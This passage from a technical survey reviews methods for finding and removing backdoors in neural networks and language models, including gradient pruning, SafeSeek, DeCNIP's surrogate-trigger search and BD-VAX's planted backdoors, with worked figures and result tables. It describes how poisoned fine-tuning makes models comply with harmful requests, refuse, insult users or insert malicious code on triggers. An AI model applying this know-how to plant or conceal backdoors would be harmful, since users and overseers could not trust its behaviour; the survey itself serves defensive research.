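Divergence must also be measured against a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can hide the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compares the internal states of backdoored chat models for harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with a trigger that makes the model comply. In the early layers, the states for harmful requests were much the same with and without the trigger. Overall, however, the states for triggered requests resembled those for harmless ones, so a defender looking for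 states that differ from those of ordinary requests would tend to miss them. The useful comparison is between the same harmful request with and without the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to create this contrast by planting their own backdoor.

The language-switching backdoor in Gaperon-8B poses a similar difficulty. Several attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers jointly detect the Latin trigger phrase. Their signal passes through the middle layers in directions that the model does not use to represent the output language, and turns into French only at the last layer. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a defence that searches the middle layers for signs of French would therefore find nothing. Because detection is spread across several heads, their individual scores may also all be low.

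A component can have a large divergence without causing the attacker's output. Zheng and colleagues define a backdoor neuron by its effect. They remove the neuron and measure how much the loss falls on triggered inputs with their correct labels. This measurement requires the trigger, so defenders use divergence as a substitute, but the two can rank neurons differently. Suppose the trigger shifts neuron A by 3 and neuron B by 0.5, both with unit variance, and each feeds directly into the score for the attacker's label, with a weight of 0.001 for A and 4 for B. The divergences are 4.5 and 0.125 nats, so A looks 36 times as suspicious, but A's shift adds only 0.003 to the score, while B's adds 2.

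## Finding suspect components by gradient

Neuron A had a far larger divergence than neuron B, but B was almost entirely responsible for producing the attacker's label. The gradient criterion would rank B above A because it combines how active a neuron is with how strongly the loss depends on it.

### The first-order score

The exact way to measure a component's influence is to switch it off, run the data through the model again and see how much the loss changes. This takes one full evaluation per component. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, replaced this test with an estimate that needs only the activations and gradients from ordinary training. They wanted to shrink image networks such as VGG-16, which has 4,224 removable units, so the exact test would have required thousands of evaluations before each cut.

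Let h be a neuron's activation on some input, and L(h) the loss as a function of that activation while everything else in the model stays the same. A Taylor expansion expresses the loss at zero through the slope at h:

L(0) = L(h) − h × (∂L / ∂h) + remainder

Without the remainder, the effect of switching the neuron off is

L(0) − L(h) ≈ −h × (∂L / ∂h)

One backward pass gives the derivatives for all neurons. Molchanov and colleagues averaged the absolute value |h × ∂L/∂h| over the examples and removed the units with the lowest averages. The formula also works for a single weight, with w in place of h. For a whole attention head, a defender can multiply the head's output by a gate, an extra factor equal to 1, and take the derivative with respect to the gate.

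Suppose a positive review contains the trigger, and the model's score for "negative" exceeds its score for "positive" by 1. The loss for the correct label is log(1 + e¹) = 1.31, and its derivative with respect to the gap between the scores is 0.73. Neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 4, so the derivative with respect to its activation is 0.73 × 4 = 2.92. The estimated effect of removing it is −0.5 × 2.92 = −1.46. For neuron A, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.001, the estimate is −0.002. B now scores about 670 times as high as A.

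The ranking is right, but the estimate for B is too large in magnitude. Removing B lowers the gap to −1 and the loss to 0.31, a true change of −1.00. The estimate would put the new loss at −0.15, but this loss is never negative. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, while the true curve flattens on the way. For neuron A, whose removal hardly moves the gap, the estimate and the true change are almost identical.

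The score can also miss components that compensate for one another. Suppose two neurons each output 1 on triggered text, and a later neuron adds them up but cannot output more than 1. A small change in either neuron has no effect, so both score zero. Removing one also has no effect, because the other still brings the sum to 1, so the defender has to remove both to stop the backdoor.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, compared such estimates with measured importance in large image classifiers and found a rank correlation above 93%. A unit's contribution changed as they removed others, so they usually removed about 2% of the units at a time and recomputed the scores. They tested the ordinary task on clean images, so their results don't show how well gradients find a backdoor.

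### How the choice of loss changes the meaning

A gradient score measures how much a component influences a particular loss. If the defender computes the loss on clean data with correct labels, a component with a score near zero is safe to cut. If the defender uses triggered data with the attacker's label as the target, a component whose removal would sharply raise the loss drives the backdoor.

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured both losses in image classifiers poisoned by six different attacks. They examined the effect of removing each filter, a group of weights that produces one output channel, and sorted the filters into four types:

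| Type of filter | Clean loss after removal | Backdoor loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Backdoor | Hardly changes | Rises |
| Hybrid | Rises | Rises |
| Redundant | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

Backdoor filters and redundant filters look alike on clean data. A defender can remove both with little loss of accuracy, but cannot tell whether removing a given filter removed any of the backdoor. Hybrid filters score high on clean data, so a defender who removes only low-scoring filters keeps them and the part of the backdoor they contain.

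Li and colleagues found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same effect on the clean loss, a difference that can be measured without a trigger. Weight size is a less reliable sign for some advanced attacks, whose backdoor filters may have small weights. Measuring the backdoor loss requires the real trigger or a surrogate that the defender has found or planted.

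### Squared gradients as an estimate of curvature

Training drives the average gradient towards zero, which can make first-order scores misleading. Suppose a weight of 1 has a gradient of +3 on half the examples and −3 on the other half. A score based on the average gradient is then 0, even though the weight strongly affects the loss on every example.

The next term of the Taylor expansion helps here:

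L(w = 0) − L(w) ≈ −w × g + ½ × w² × H

In this formula, g is the average gradient and H is the second derivative, or curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as w changes. When g is close to zero, the curvature term determines the result. Computing H exactly is rarely practical, because for a whole model it is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. For an image classifier with 11 million weights, H has about 120 trillion entries.

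The usual shortcut is to square the gradient on each example and then average:

F = average of (∂L_i / ∂w)²

where L_i is the loss on example i. This average is an estimate of a quantity that statisticians call the Fisher information. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, and the model's probabilities match how often each answer really occurs, F equals the average curvature. Real models meet this condition only roughly. For the weight in the example, F is 9, so the estimated rise in loss from removing it is ½ × 1² × 9 = 4.5.

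The gradients have to be squared before they are averaged, since positive and negative values otherwise cancel. Molchanov and colleagues (2019) met the same problem within large groups of weights. When they summed the contributions of a group's weights before squaring, the score correlated very little with the group's true importance.

Methods for compressing language models also use this shortcut. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) treats the first-order term as negligible and replaces the matrix of second derivatives with products of gradients. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) points out that the gradients still take considerable computing time and memory. For backdoor removal, F computed on clean data estimates how far a defender can change a weight before normal performance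 suffers.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

A gradient score on clean data is computed at the model's current weights, where backdoor neurons have little effect on the loss. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead studied the effect of small changes to the weights. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights w by (1 + δ) and its bias b by (1 + ξ), choosing δ and ξ within ±ε to maximize the loss on clean data.

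Backdoored image classifiers made more errors under this treatment than a clean one. In most of these errors, they predicted the attacker's label, although no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang's explanation is that a backdoor neuron is nearly inactive on clean images, but slightly larger weights can activate it. Clean data can therefore be used to find the neuron.

Their defence uses this in four steps:

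1. The defender gives every neuron a mask m, initially 1, which multiplies its incoming weights.
2. The defender draws small random values for δ and ξ, computes the gradient of the clean loss with respect to them, and moves each by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Values beyond the limit return to it.
3. The defender adjusts the masks by a gradient step to reduce α × L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) × L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b), and keeps them between 0 and 1. The α term preserves clean accuracy, and the other term lowers the masks of neurons that the perturbation can exploit.
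4. After 2,000 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the defender removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, attack success rate (ASR) fell from above 92% to below 1% for five of six attacks, and to 4.0% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, without repair fine-tuning. When they left out the perturbation, ASR stayed high throughout mask training and no mask came close to zero.

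The result depends on how hard the defender searches for damaging perturbations. Against an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, a perturbation limit of 0.1 left ASR at 65.2% with one gradient step per round and 0.9% with ten. At a limit of 0.4, ASR was 0.5% with one step and 31.3% with ten, because the stronger search made too many healthy neurons look sensitive. Clean accuracy would not have revealed this failure, since the setting that left ASR at 31.3% had the highest clean accuracy of the eight that Wu and Wang tried on this attack. They suggest tuning the method on a known attack first.

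A later method for image classifiers, *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, also makes the model worse to expose the backdoor. It maximises the model's error on a few clean samples, then minimises it on the same samples.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning has transferred poorly to larger models that combine images and text. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* adapted it to two such models and tested it against six attacks on two tasks. On LLaVA-1.5, ASR after pruning ranged from 0.2% to 99.0%. In the 0.2% case, pruning also lowered the model's score on questions about clean images from 66.4 to 18.0. On Qwen3-VL, ASR stayed above 94% in all 12 tests. The paper proposes a rival method, and the triggers were in the images rather than the text, but these figures still give little reason to expect the 2021 results from a language model.

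### Six ways to prune attention heads

Chapagain and colleagues tested a gradient score directly on a language model, the base version of BERT. They scored each attention head by

I = Σ ‖∂L / ∂W_key‖₂

where W_key is one of the sets of weights that determine where the head attends, L is the loss on clean data, and the sum runs over batches of examples. Because the formula doesn't multiply the gradient by the weights, it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the effect of removing the head.

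The pruning steps follow PURE, with this score in place of the variance, except that the defender removes heads in small groups and restores the most important ones from the last group when validation accuracy falls below 85%. The clean training set was large, with 60,570 sentences from SST-2.

The comparison included five other strategies. One penalises large weights during the final fine-tuning. Layer-wise pruning is the simplified version of PURE described earlier. Randomised pruning builds several models by removing heads at random, then combines the models. Reinforcement-learning pruning usually removes heads with low variance but sometimes removes random ones, and checks accuracy after each removal. Bayesian pruning switches off random parts of the network, measures each head's uncertainty, and removes the heads with the lowest.

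The table gives label flip rates and clean accuracy on SST-2 for the sentence-structure attack HiddenKiller and the writing-style attack StyleBkd. The maximum-entropy fine-tuning baseline encourages uncertain predictions early in training to disrupt the backdoor.

| Method | HiddenKiller flip rate | HiddenKiller clean accuracy | StyleBkd flip rate | StyleBkd clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
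| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73% | 91.94% | 35.37% | 92.26% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 33.35% | 91.53% | 28.22% | 91.29% |
| Maximum-entropy fine-tuning | 49.16% | 91.42% | 29.77% | 91.69% |
| PURE | 34.53% | 91.55% | 29.53% | 91.67% |
| Gradient pruning | 31.71% | 91.61% | 30.29% | 91.32% |
| Gradient pruning with weight penalty | 33.62% | 92.69% | 31.56% | 90.96% |
| Layer-wise pruning | 37.35% | 92.55% | 33.01% | 92.53% |
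| Randomised pruning | 37.54% | 92.42% | 32.31% | 92.60% |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.54% | 92.70% | 28.11% | 92.83% |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.37% | 92.61% | 29.52% | 92.59% |

Gradient pruning had the lowest flip rate for HiddenKiller, but nearly a third of the triggered reviews still received the attacker's label. Zhao and colleagues found a flip rate of 25.5% for an unpoisoned BERT. Gradient pruning reduced the backdoor's effect from about 16 points above that baseline to 6, so nearly 40% of the effect remained. For StyleBkd, with a baseline of 17.8%, about 70% remained.

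These shares may be too high, because pruning can raise the baseline. If the baseline for HiddenKiller were the clean model's 30.3% after PURE, gradient pruning would be only 1.4 points above it. Chapagain and colleagues did not report results for a clean model after their own pruning, so the remainder is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much the pruning contributed. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 without pruning reduced the HiddenKiller flip rate to 33.35%, with a spread of about 3.9 points between runs. Gradient pruning did only 1.6 points better, which is well within that spread. For StyleBkd, the higher learning rate did better than gradient pruning and nearly matched the best strategy. Gradient pruning's weak results are unsurprising, because a low gradient on clean data indicates that a head is expendable, not that it carries any of the backdoor.

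### SafeSeek

If the trigger is known, gradients can locate the backdoor much more precisely. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a circuit, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. It trains a mask for every neuron at the same time, so the search can account for how neurons work together. It doesn't rely on first-order scores, which assume that the loss responds linearly to each component. "Neuron" here also includes single outputs of the weight matrices inside attention layers.

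Each neuron has a trainable number z, which a sigmoid function turns into a mask between 0 and 1. In the forward pass, the method rounds the mask to 0 or 1, so each neuron is fully off or fully on. Rounding has no useful derivative, so in the backward pass the method uses a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if there were no rounding. In one test without the estimator, ASR still fell to zero, but so did the model's score on mathematics problems, which means the training had ruined the model.

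SafeSeek trains two sets of masks. One selects a clean subnetwork C from the poisoned model M, using the loss

ℓ(C(x), M(x)) + ℓ(C(x with trigger), M(x))

where ℓ measures the mismatch between two outputs. The subnetwork has to answer as the full model answers x without the trigger, whether or not the trigger is present. The other set selects a small backdoor circuit that gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs and departs from the model's normal output on clean ones. A further penalty keeps the clean subnetwork large and the circuit small, and discourages overlap. To clean the model, the defender removes the neurons that the clean subnetwork leaves out.

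Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. A nonsense phrase made the model refuse harmless requests, "cf" made it comply with harmful ones, and a poetic style made it mislabel news articles. Mask training used 100 examples and took about half an hour. The table shows values before and after removal. "New texts" come from a different dataset but contain the same trigger. GSM8K tests mathematics, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

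| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, familiar texts | ASR, new texts | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% | 72.5% → 72.0% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| LLaMA, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 72.6% → 70.9% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| LLaMA, mislabelling | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% | 73.8% → 73.3% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
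| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 80.3% → 86.3% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 86.1% → 82.8% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% | 88.9% → 86.5% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

Removal worked best on the refusal backdoor in LLaMA. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, held steady at 56.6% before removal and 57.0% after. Removal was least effective against the poetic trigger in LLaMA, which still worked on 30.1% of new texts.

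Yu and colleagues masked only whole attention heads, a coarser target, to remove the LLaMA refusal backdoor. Masking 3.61% of the heads left ASR at 6.6% on familiar texts and 14.4% on new ones. Part of that backdoor therefore probably lies outside the heads, where head pruning can't remove it.

For the refusal backdoor in LLaMA, Yu and colleagues found that the circuit that reproduced the attack on its own contained 1.7% of the neurons, and that its overlap with the clean subnetwork was also 1.7%. Nearly the whole circuit therefore remains in the cleaned model, and the 0.42% of neurons that the defender removes are mostly different ones. This is evidence against their conclusion that backdoor circuits are separate from the components behind normal ability. Removal may disable the backdoor by cutting a few neurons it depends on, while leaving most of the neurons that can carry it out.

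SafeSeek trains both sets of masks on triggered inputs, and the circuit's masks also need the attacker's target outputs, so a user who has only a downloaded model and clean text cannot run it. The tests used the same trigger to train the masks and to measure ASR, so they don't show whether variants of the trigger still work.

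## Working without the real trigger

SafeSeek could isolate a backdoor because it ran text with and without the trigger. The divergence and gradient criteria are most informative when both kinds of text are available, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

A defender who doesn't know the real trigger can use a surrogate. They can either search the suspect model for a string that sets off the hidden behaviour, or plant a new backdoor with a trigger of their own. A string found by searching lets the defender study the attacker's own backdoor, unless the string exploits some other weakness. Planting always yields a working trigger, but it helps only if the planted backdoor depends on the same components as the attacker's. A defender who has caught some triggered inputs in use may not need a surrogate.

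### Searching for trigger-like tokens

DeCNIP, a method from July 2026, is for chat models with a backdoor that makes them comply with harmful requests. As *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found, such a model processes a triggered harmful request much like a harmless one. DeCNIP therefore searches for a string m that makes the model's output for harmful requests resemble its output for harmless ones. It minimises

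F(m) = Σ CrossEntropy( M(m + x), M(y) )

where x is a harmful request, y is a harmless one, and M gives the model's output distribution. The search has five steps:

1. The defender starts with three neutral tokens, "!!!".
2. For each position, the gradient of F with respect to the token's embedding gives a first-order estimate of which replacements would lower F most. The defender keeps the candidates that really do lower it.
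3. The defender makes a batch of copies of the string, changes one random token in each, and keeps the copy with the lowest F.
4. The defender puts this string in front of 50 harmful requests, and accepts it as a surrogate trigger if the model complies often enough.
5. The defender repeats steps 2 to 4 to collect several surrogates.

The resulting surrogate triggers look nothing like the real ones. For a Llama-3.1-8B model with the trigger "BadMagic", one surrogate was "! grpc!", which drew harmful answers to 80.0% of the test questions, compared with 82.8% for the real trigger. On each of five models, the surrogates' average attack success rate (ASR) was within three percentage points of the real triggers' average.

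However, the acceptance threshold in step 4 was 90% of the real trigger's ASR, which a defender wouldn't know. A surrogate may also have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the search follows GCG, an attack that finds strings that make ordinary chat models ignore their safety training. On one backdoored Gemma-2-9B model, a surrogate reached an ASR of 56.7%, compared with 36.9% for the real trigger, so the string probably exploited more than the backdoor. Running the same search on each model before poisoning would show whether it finds such strings without a backdoor, but the paper reports no such test.

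DeCNIP then uses the surrogates to look for suspect neurons in each layer's MLP block. It measures a neuron's average activation on harmful requests with a surrogate and compares it with the average on harmful and harmless requests without one. It selects the neuron if both averages are positive and the surrogate raises the activation by more than both a fixed amount and a fixed percentage. For two of the three weight matrices in each block, it also selects neurons whose average activation changes sign and shifts by more than the fixed amount.

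For Llama-2-7B, the thresholds are an absolute increase of 1 and a relative increase of 25% in a neuron's activation. A neuron that rises from 2.0 to 3.5 meets both. One that rises from 8.0 to 9.5 also gains 1.5, but that is only 19%, so DeCNIP does not select it. A neuron that goes from −0.4 to 0.9 qualifies because its sign changes. A neuron that falls from 3.0 to 0.5 does not qualify, although the trigger affects it strongly. DeCNIP uses gradients to search for the string but chooses neurons by divergence alone.

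The tests covered four attacks, two that train the backdoor into the model and two that edit its weights directly. The table shows average ASR on 712 harmful questions and the share of HumanEval programming problems that the model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after, real triggers | ASR after, surrogates | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4% | 10.5% | 9.4% | 11.3% → 10.7% |
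| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 49.0% → 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 30.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% | 45.9% → 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 74.8% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 80.8% → 79.2% |

(The surrogate figures for Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 are averages of the detailed results for each attack. The paper's summary gives 0.26% and 0.01%, which don't match those results.)

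These results are much better than those of the two head-pruning methods on the same models. PURE and the gradient pruning of Chapagain and colleagues left an average ASR of about 31% and roughly halved the models' scores on a dialogue test. On the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat, DeCNIP reduced average ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%. It was weakest on Llama-2-7B, where two of the four backdoors still worked about 16% of the time.

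DeCNIP selected only 0.04% to 0.13% of the neurons, but they also matter for normal ability, so the method multiplies their weights by 0.1 instead of removing them. Setting the weights to zero in a Llama-3.1 model reduced its HumanEval score from 48.9% to 0.5%. How much the weights need to be reduced also differs between models. Multiplying by 0.25 left the attack success rate at 1.8% on Llama-3.1 but at 41.7% on Qwen3.

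The defender needs to know what kind of behaviour to search for. A backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests or insert insecure code would not make harmful requests look harmless, so minimising F would not steer the search towards its trigger.

### Planting known backdoors

A defender who plants their own backdoor doesn't need to search for a trigger. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) developed a method, later called BD-VAX, that plants several different backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for the weights that change in all of them. They compare this to a vaccine, which exposes the immune system to features that many variants of a virus share.

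Li and Kim first examined where a backdoor's weight changes are. In a poisoned Llama-2-7B, the backdoor still worked after they undid all the changes to the attention heads, but it stopped working when they undid all the changes to the MLP blocks. The MLP changes were highly redundant. Undoing them in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks had no effect, wherever those blocks were, and the backdoor survived when the changes were shuffled between blocks. Attention seemed to amplify the trigger's signal, because when the attention changes were also undone, undoing the MLP changes in four to six blocks was enough to stop the backdoor.

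To find suspect channels without the attacker's trigger, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. The defender chooses a trigger, a malicious behaviour and 500 ordinary instructions with answers.
2. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the suspect model on these examples plus poisoned versions of them, and another copy on the clean examples only.
3. The defender subtracts the weights of the clean-trained copy from those of the poisoned copy.
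4. The defender repeats this for six variants, with different triggers and clean examples, and scores each channel by how it changed across all six.

The clean-trained copy is there to remove the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. If both copies learn to write in the style of the new instructions, for example, that change largely disappears in the subtraction. So does any backdoor the attacker planted, because both copies inherit it. The method therefore measures only the backdoors the defender planted, and it depends on the attacker having used the same channels.

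The score for channel j over N variants is

s_j = average of ‖Δ_{i,j}‖ + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δ_{i,j}, Δ_{k,j}))

Here Δ_{i,j} is the difference in channel j's weights for variant i, and ‖Δ‖ is its length. The second average runs over all pairs of variants. The cosine is 1 if two differences point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01.

Suppose there are two variants and a channel has two weights. If the differences are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), their lengths are 0.5 and 1.0 and their cosine is 1, so the score is 0.75 + 0.01 = 0.76. If the second difference is (0.8, −0.6), its length is still 1.0 but the cosine is 0, so the score is 0.75. With a λ this small, agreement in direction adds at most 0.01.

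The defender then resets the highest-scoring 3% of channels in Llama-2-7B, or 8% in Llama-2-13B, and fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for backdoors with the trigger "BadMagic", which make the model either insult the user or refuse the request. The comparison method, Fine-Pruning, used the same amount of fine-tuning.

| Model and backdoor | No defence | Fine-Pruning | BD-VAX |
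|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 59.3% | 18.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 79.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 98.9% | 59.1% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 100.0% | 83.7% | 30.2% |

BD-VAX did far better than Fine-Pruning in three of the four cases, so the choice of channels matters. It also reduced ASR from 67.4% to 2.0% for a CodeLlama-7B backdoor that inserts malicious code. On Mistral-7B, treating only the MLP blocks was not enough. In one test on that model, where the defender could change only a small set of added weights, also treating two attention heads left ASR at 53.3%, and treating eight left it at 8.1%.

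Li and Kim claim that the recurring changes mark a shared mechanism that binds a trigger to a behaviour, whatever the trigger or behaviour is. Part of their evidence supports this. For the refusal backdoor, ASR after removal was 40.9% with one planted variant and 10.7% with six, so averaging over several variants finds better channels. The direction of the changes mattered very little. Ranking by length alone gave an ASR of 10.3%, slightly lower than ranking by the full score, while ranking by direction alone left it at 77.0%.

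The most direct test of the claim went against it. Li and Kim scored the channels using planted insult backdoors and applied the result to other models. ASR was at most 5.0% for four other attacks that also produced insults. For a backdoor that produced refusals, it fell only from 98.8% to 84.3%, even though the trigger was the same word. With variants built for the refusal attack, ASR was 7.5%. The defender therefore doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a good guess about the behaviour, which is a lot to know in advance because a downloaded model could contain almost any kind of backdoor.

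### Learning from flagged inputs

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only when the model receives the trigger. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) takes advantage of this by monitoring a classifier in use, flagging inputs that look triggered, and training the model to behave differently on them. The defender starts with a small clean dataset and does not need to identify the trigger.

The detector combines two measures of how the model processes an input. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the input's internal representation f from the average c of the clean examples:

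distance = √( (f − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − c) )

Σ describes how the clean representations vary. For a single number, the formula gives its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If clean inputs average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 has a distance of 4. The detector uses the three layers that best separate the classes on clean data.

The other measure is based on how the representation changes from layer to layer. The detector applies singular value decomposition to these changes, which splits them into independent directions and gives the strength of each. It then divides the largest strength by the total, so strengths of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 0.6. A high value means that the layers keep pushing the representation in one direction, which a trigger may cause. Hu and colleagues put both measures on a common scale, add them with adjustable weights, and set the alarm threshold to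 flag about 5% of clean inputs.

Removal then uses distillation in reverse. In ordinary distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". Here the teacher is the poisoned model and the student is a copy of it with a small set of extra trainable weights. The student minimises

loss = −λ₁ × D(student‖teacher) on flagged inputs + λ₂ × task loss on clean inputs

where D is the KL divergence. The minus sign rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher on flagged inputs, and the task loss preserves its accuracy on clean ones.

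Suppose the teacher gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 on a flagged review. The divergence is 0 when the student does the same, 1.6 nats when it gives the two labels equal probability, and 4.5 nats when it gives the other label 0.99. The training therefore pushes the student beyond equal probabilities towards the other label, which is the correct one when there are only two. In a task with more labels, nothing in this term favours the correct label over the other wrong ones.

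On SST-2, ASR after removal was between 0% and 5.8% across four attacks and four models, including BERT and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Clean accuracy was mostly around 90%, but fell as low as 83.5% for one Qwen model. Removal also worked when the detector performed poorly. For a sentence-structure trigger on BERT, it missed 44% of triggered inputs, but ASR after removal was only 5.5%. The student evidently generalized from the flagged inputs to those the detector had missed.

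Hu and colleagues report an ASR of exactly zero in several cases. This is lower than a clean model's usual error rate and may indicate overcorrection. The student may have learned to associate the trigger with the opposite label, which would leave a backdoor that an attacker could use to force that label. ASR can't detect this because it counts only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's target label.

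False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. On SST-2, the detector missed an average of 10.0% of triggered inputs and flagged 6.7% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 inputs contain the trigger, the detector would flag 9 of them along with about 66 clean ones. The student would then learn mainly to disagree with correct answers. If the attacker has not yet used the trigger, the student has no triggered inputs to learn from.

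### Repairing from one reported failure

Sometimes a user has only one bad output as evidence of a backdoor. Patcher is designed to repair the model from that single reported failure. It uses gradient saliency to locate the trigger in the input and KL divergence to constrain the repair.

Gradient saliency, the gradient part of X-GRAAD's score, is larger for words that strongly affect the output. Deleting the suspect words gives the defender a version of the text without the trigger to compare with the original. Saliency suits triggers that consist of a few distinct words. If the trigger is a sentence structure or writing style, its influence is spread over the whole text, so individual words may not stand out.

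One example gives little information about how the model should behave on other inputs, so the repair needs a constraint. Without one, a chat model could correct a single harmful answer by refusing every request. A penalty on the KL divergence between the original and repaired models' outputs on ordinary text discourages this. If the original model gives a useful answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1, swapping them adds 0.8 × log 9, or about 1.8 nats, to the divergence on every ordinary request. A repair that changes the output only when the trigger is present adds almost nothing. But the penalty also preserves any second backdoor that isn't covered by the failure report, because ordinary text doesn't activate it.

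### Whether removing one backdoor weakens others

Planting a surrogate trigger makes sense only if disabling the planted backdoor also disables the attacker's. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They put several backdoors in the same model, removed one, and measured the effect on the others.

The study used six models from three families, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It tested eight backdoors of four kinds. Two switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Each backdoor had its own trigger of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

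To remove a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web text with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the examples. The normal continuation followed each trigger, which taught the model to ignore it. Training took 20 steps of 1,024 texts each, and about 200 of these texts contained the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, a control model trained the same way but without triggers showed no change in the ASR of any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain what happened to the other backdoors.

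On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed the case of the text also suppressed the French backdoor. The effect mostly worked in both directions. Removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact.

Fixed-sentence backdoors were the clearest failure. In all the models, they persisted when other kinds of backdoor were removed, and on Llama-3.1-8B their average ASR stayed near 100%. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language.

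This pattern is consistent with BD-VAX's failure to transfer from insults to refusals, since a refusal is also close to a fixed sentence. It also means that Microsoft's scanner is best at detecting the kind of backdoor most likely to survive indirect removal.

To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal did inside the model. They gave the model texts containing the trigger of backdoor b and measured how far each attention head and MLP block's activation had moved after a removal. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance, is

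CASD(a, b) = Σ_c | d_a(c) − d_b(c) |

where d_a(c) is the average movement of component c after the removal of backdoor a, and d_b(c) is its movement after the removal of b itself. Suppose that removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If removing the German one moves them by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. If removing "BOB" moves them by 0, 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.8.

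Transfer tended to succeed when the distance was small. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was around 0.9 for the Llama and Qwen models and around 0.7 for the two Gaperon models. ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. But some correlation is almost inevitable, because any training that stops the French output must change the activations on texts with the French trigger. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions count as identical. Computing it requires the backdoor's trigger, so a defender can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear.

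Gaperon provided the most realistic test. Its developers had included the French and German backdoors in the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. On the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. Bouger and colleagues propose the same procedure as a defence, in which a defender plants a new backdoor in a model that already has an older one and then removes the new one.

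The main reason for caution about this proposal is that all eight triggers consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text, so the models may have learned to ignore that pattern in general. One further test on Llama-3.1-8B instead used a row of ten owl emojis as the trigger for a positive tone. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. Bouger and colleagues attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, since these two were not among the pairs that affected each other most. The study also retrained whole models rather than suppressing selected components, so it doesn't show that the backdoors share particular neurons that a defender could find and remove.

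## Combining divergence and gradient

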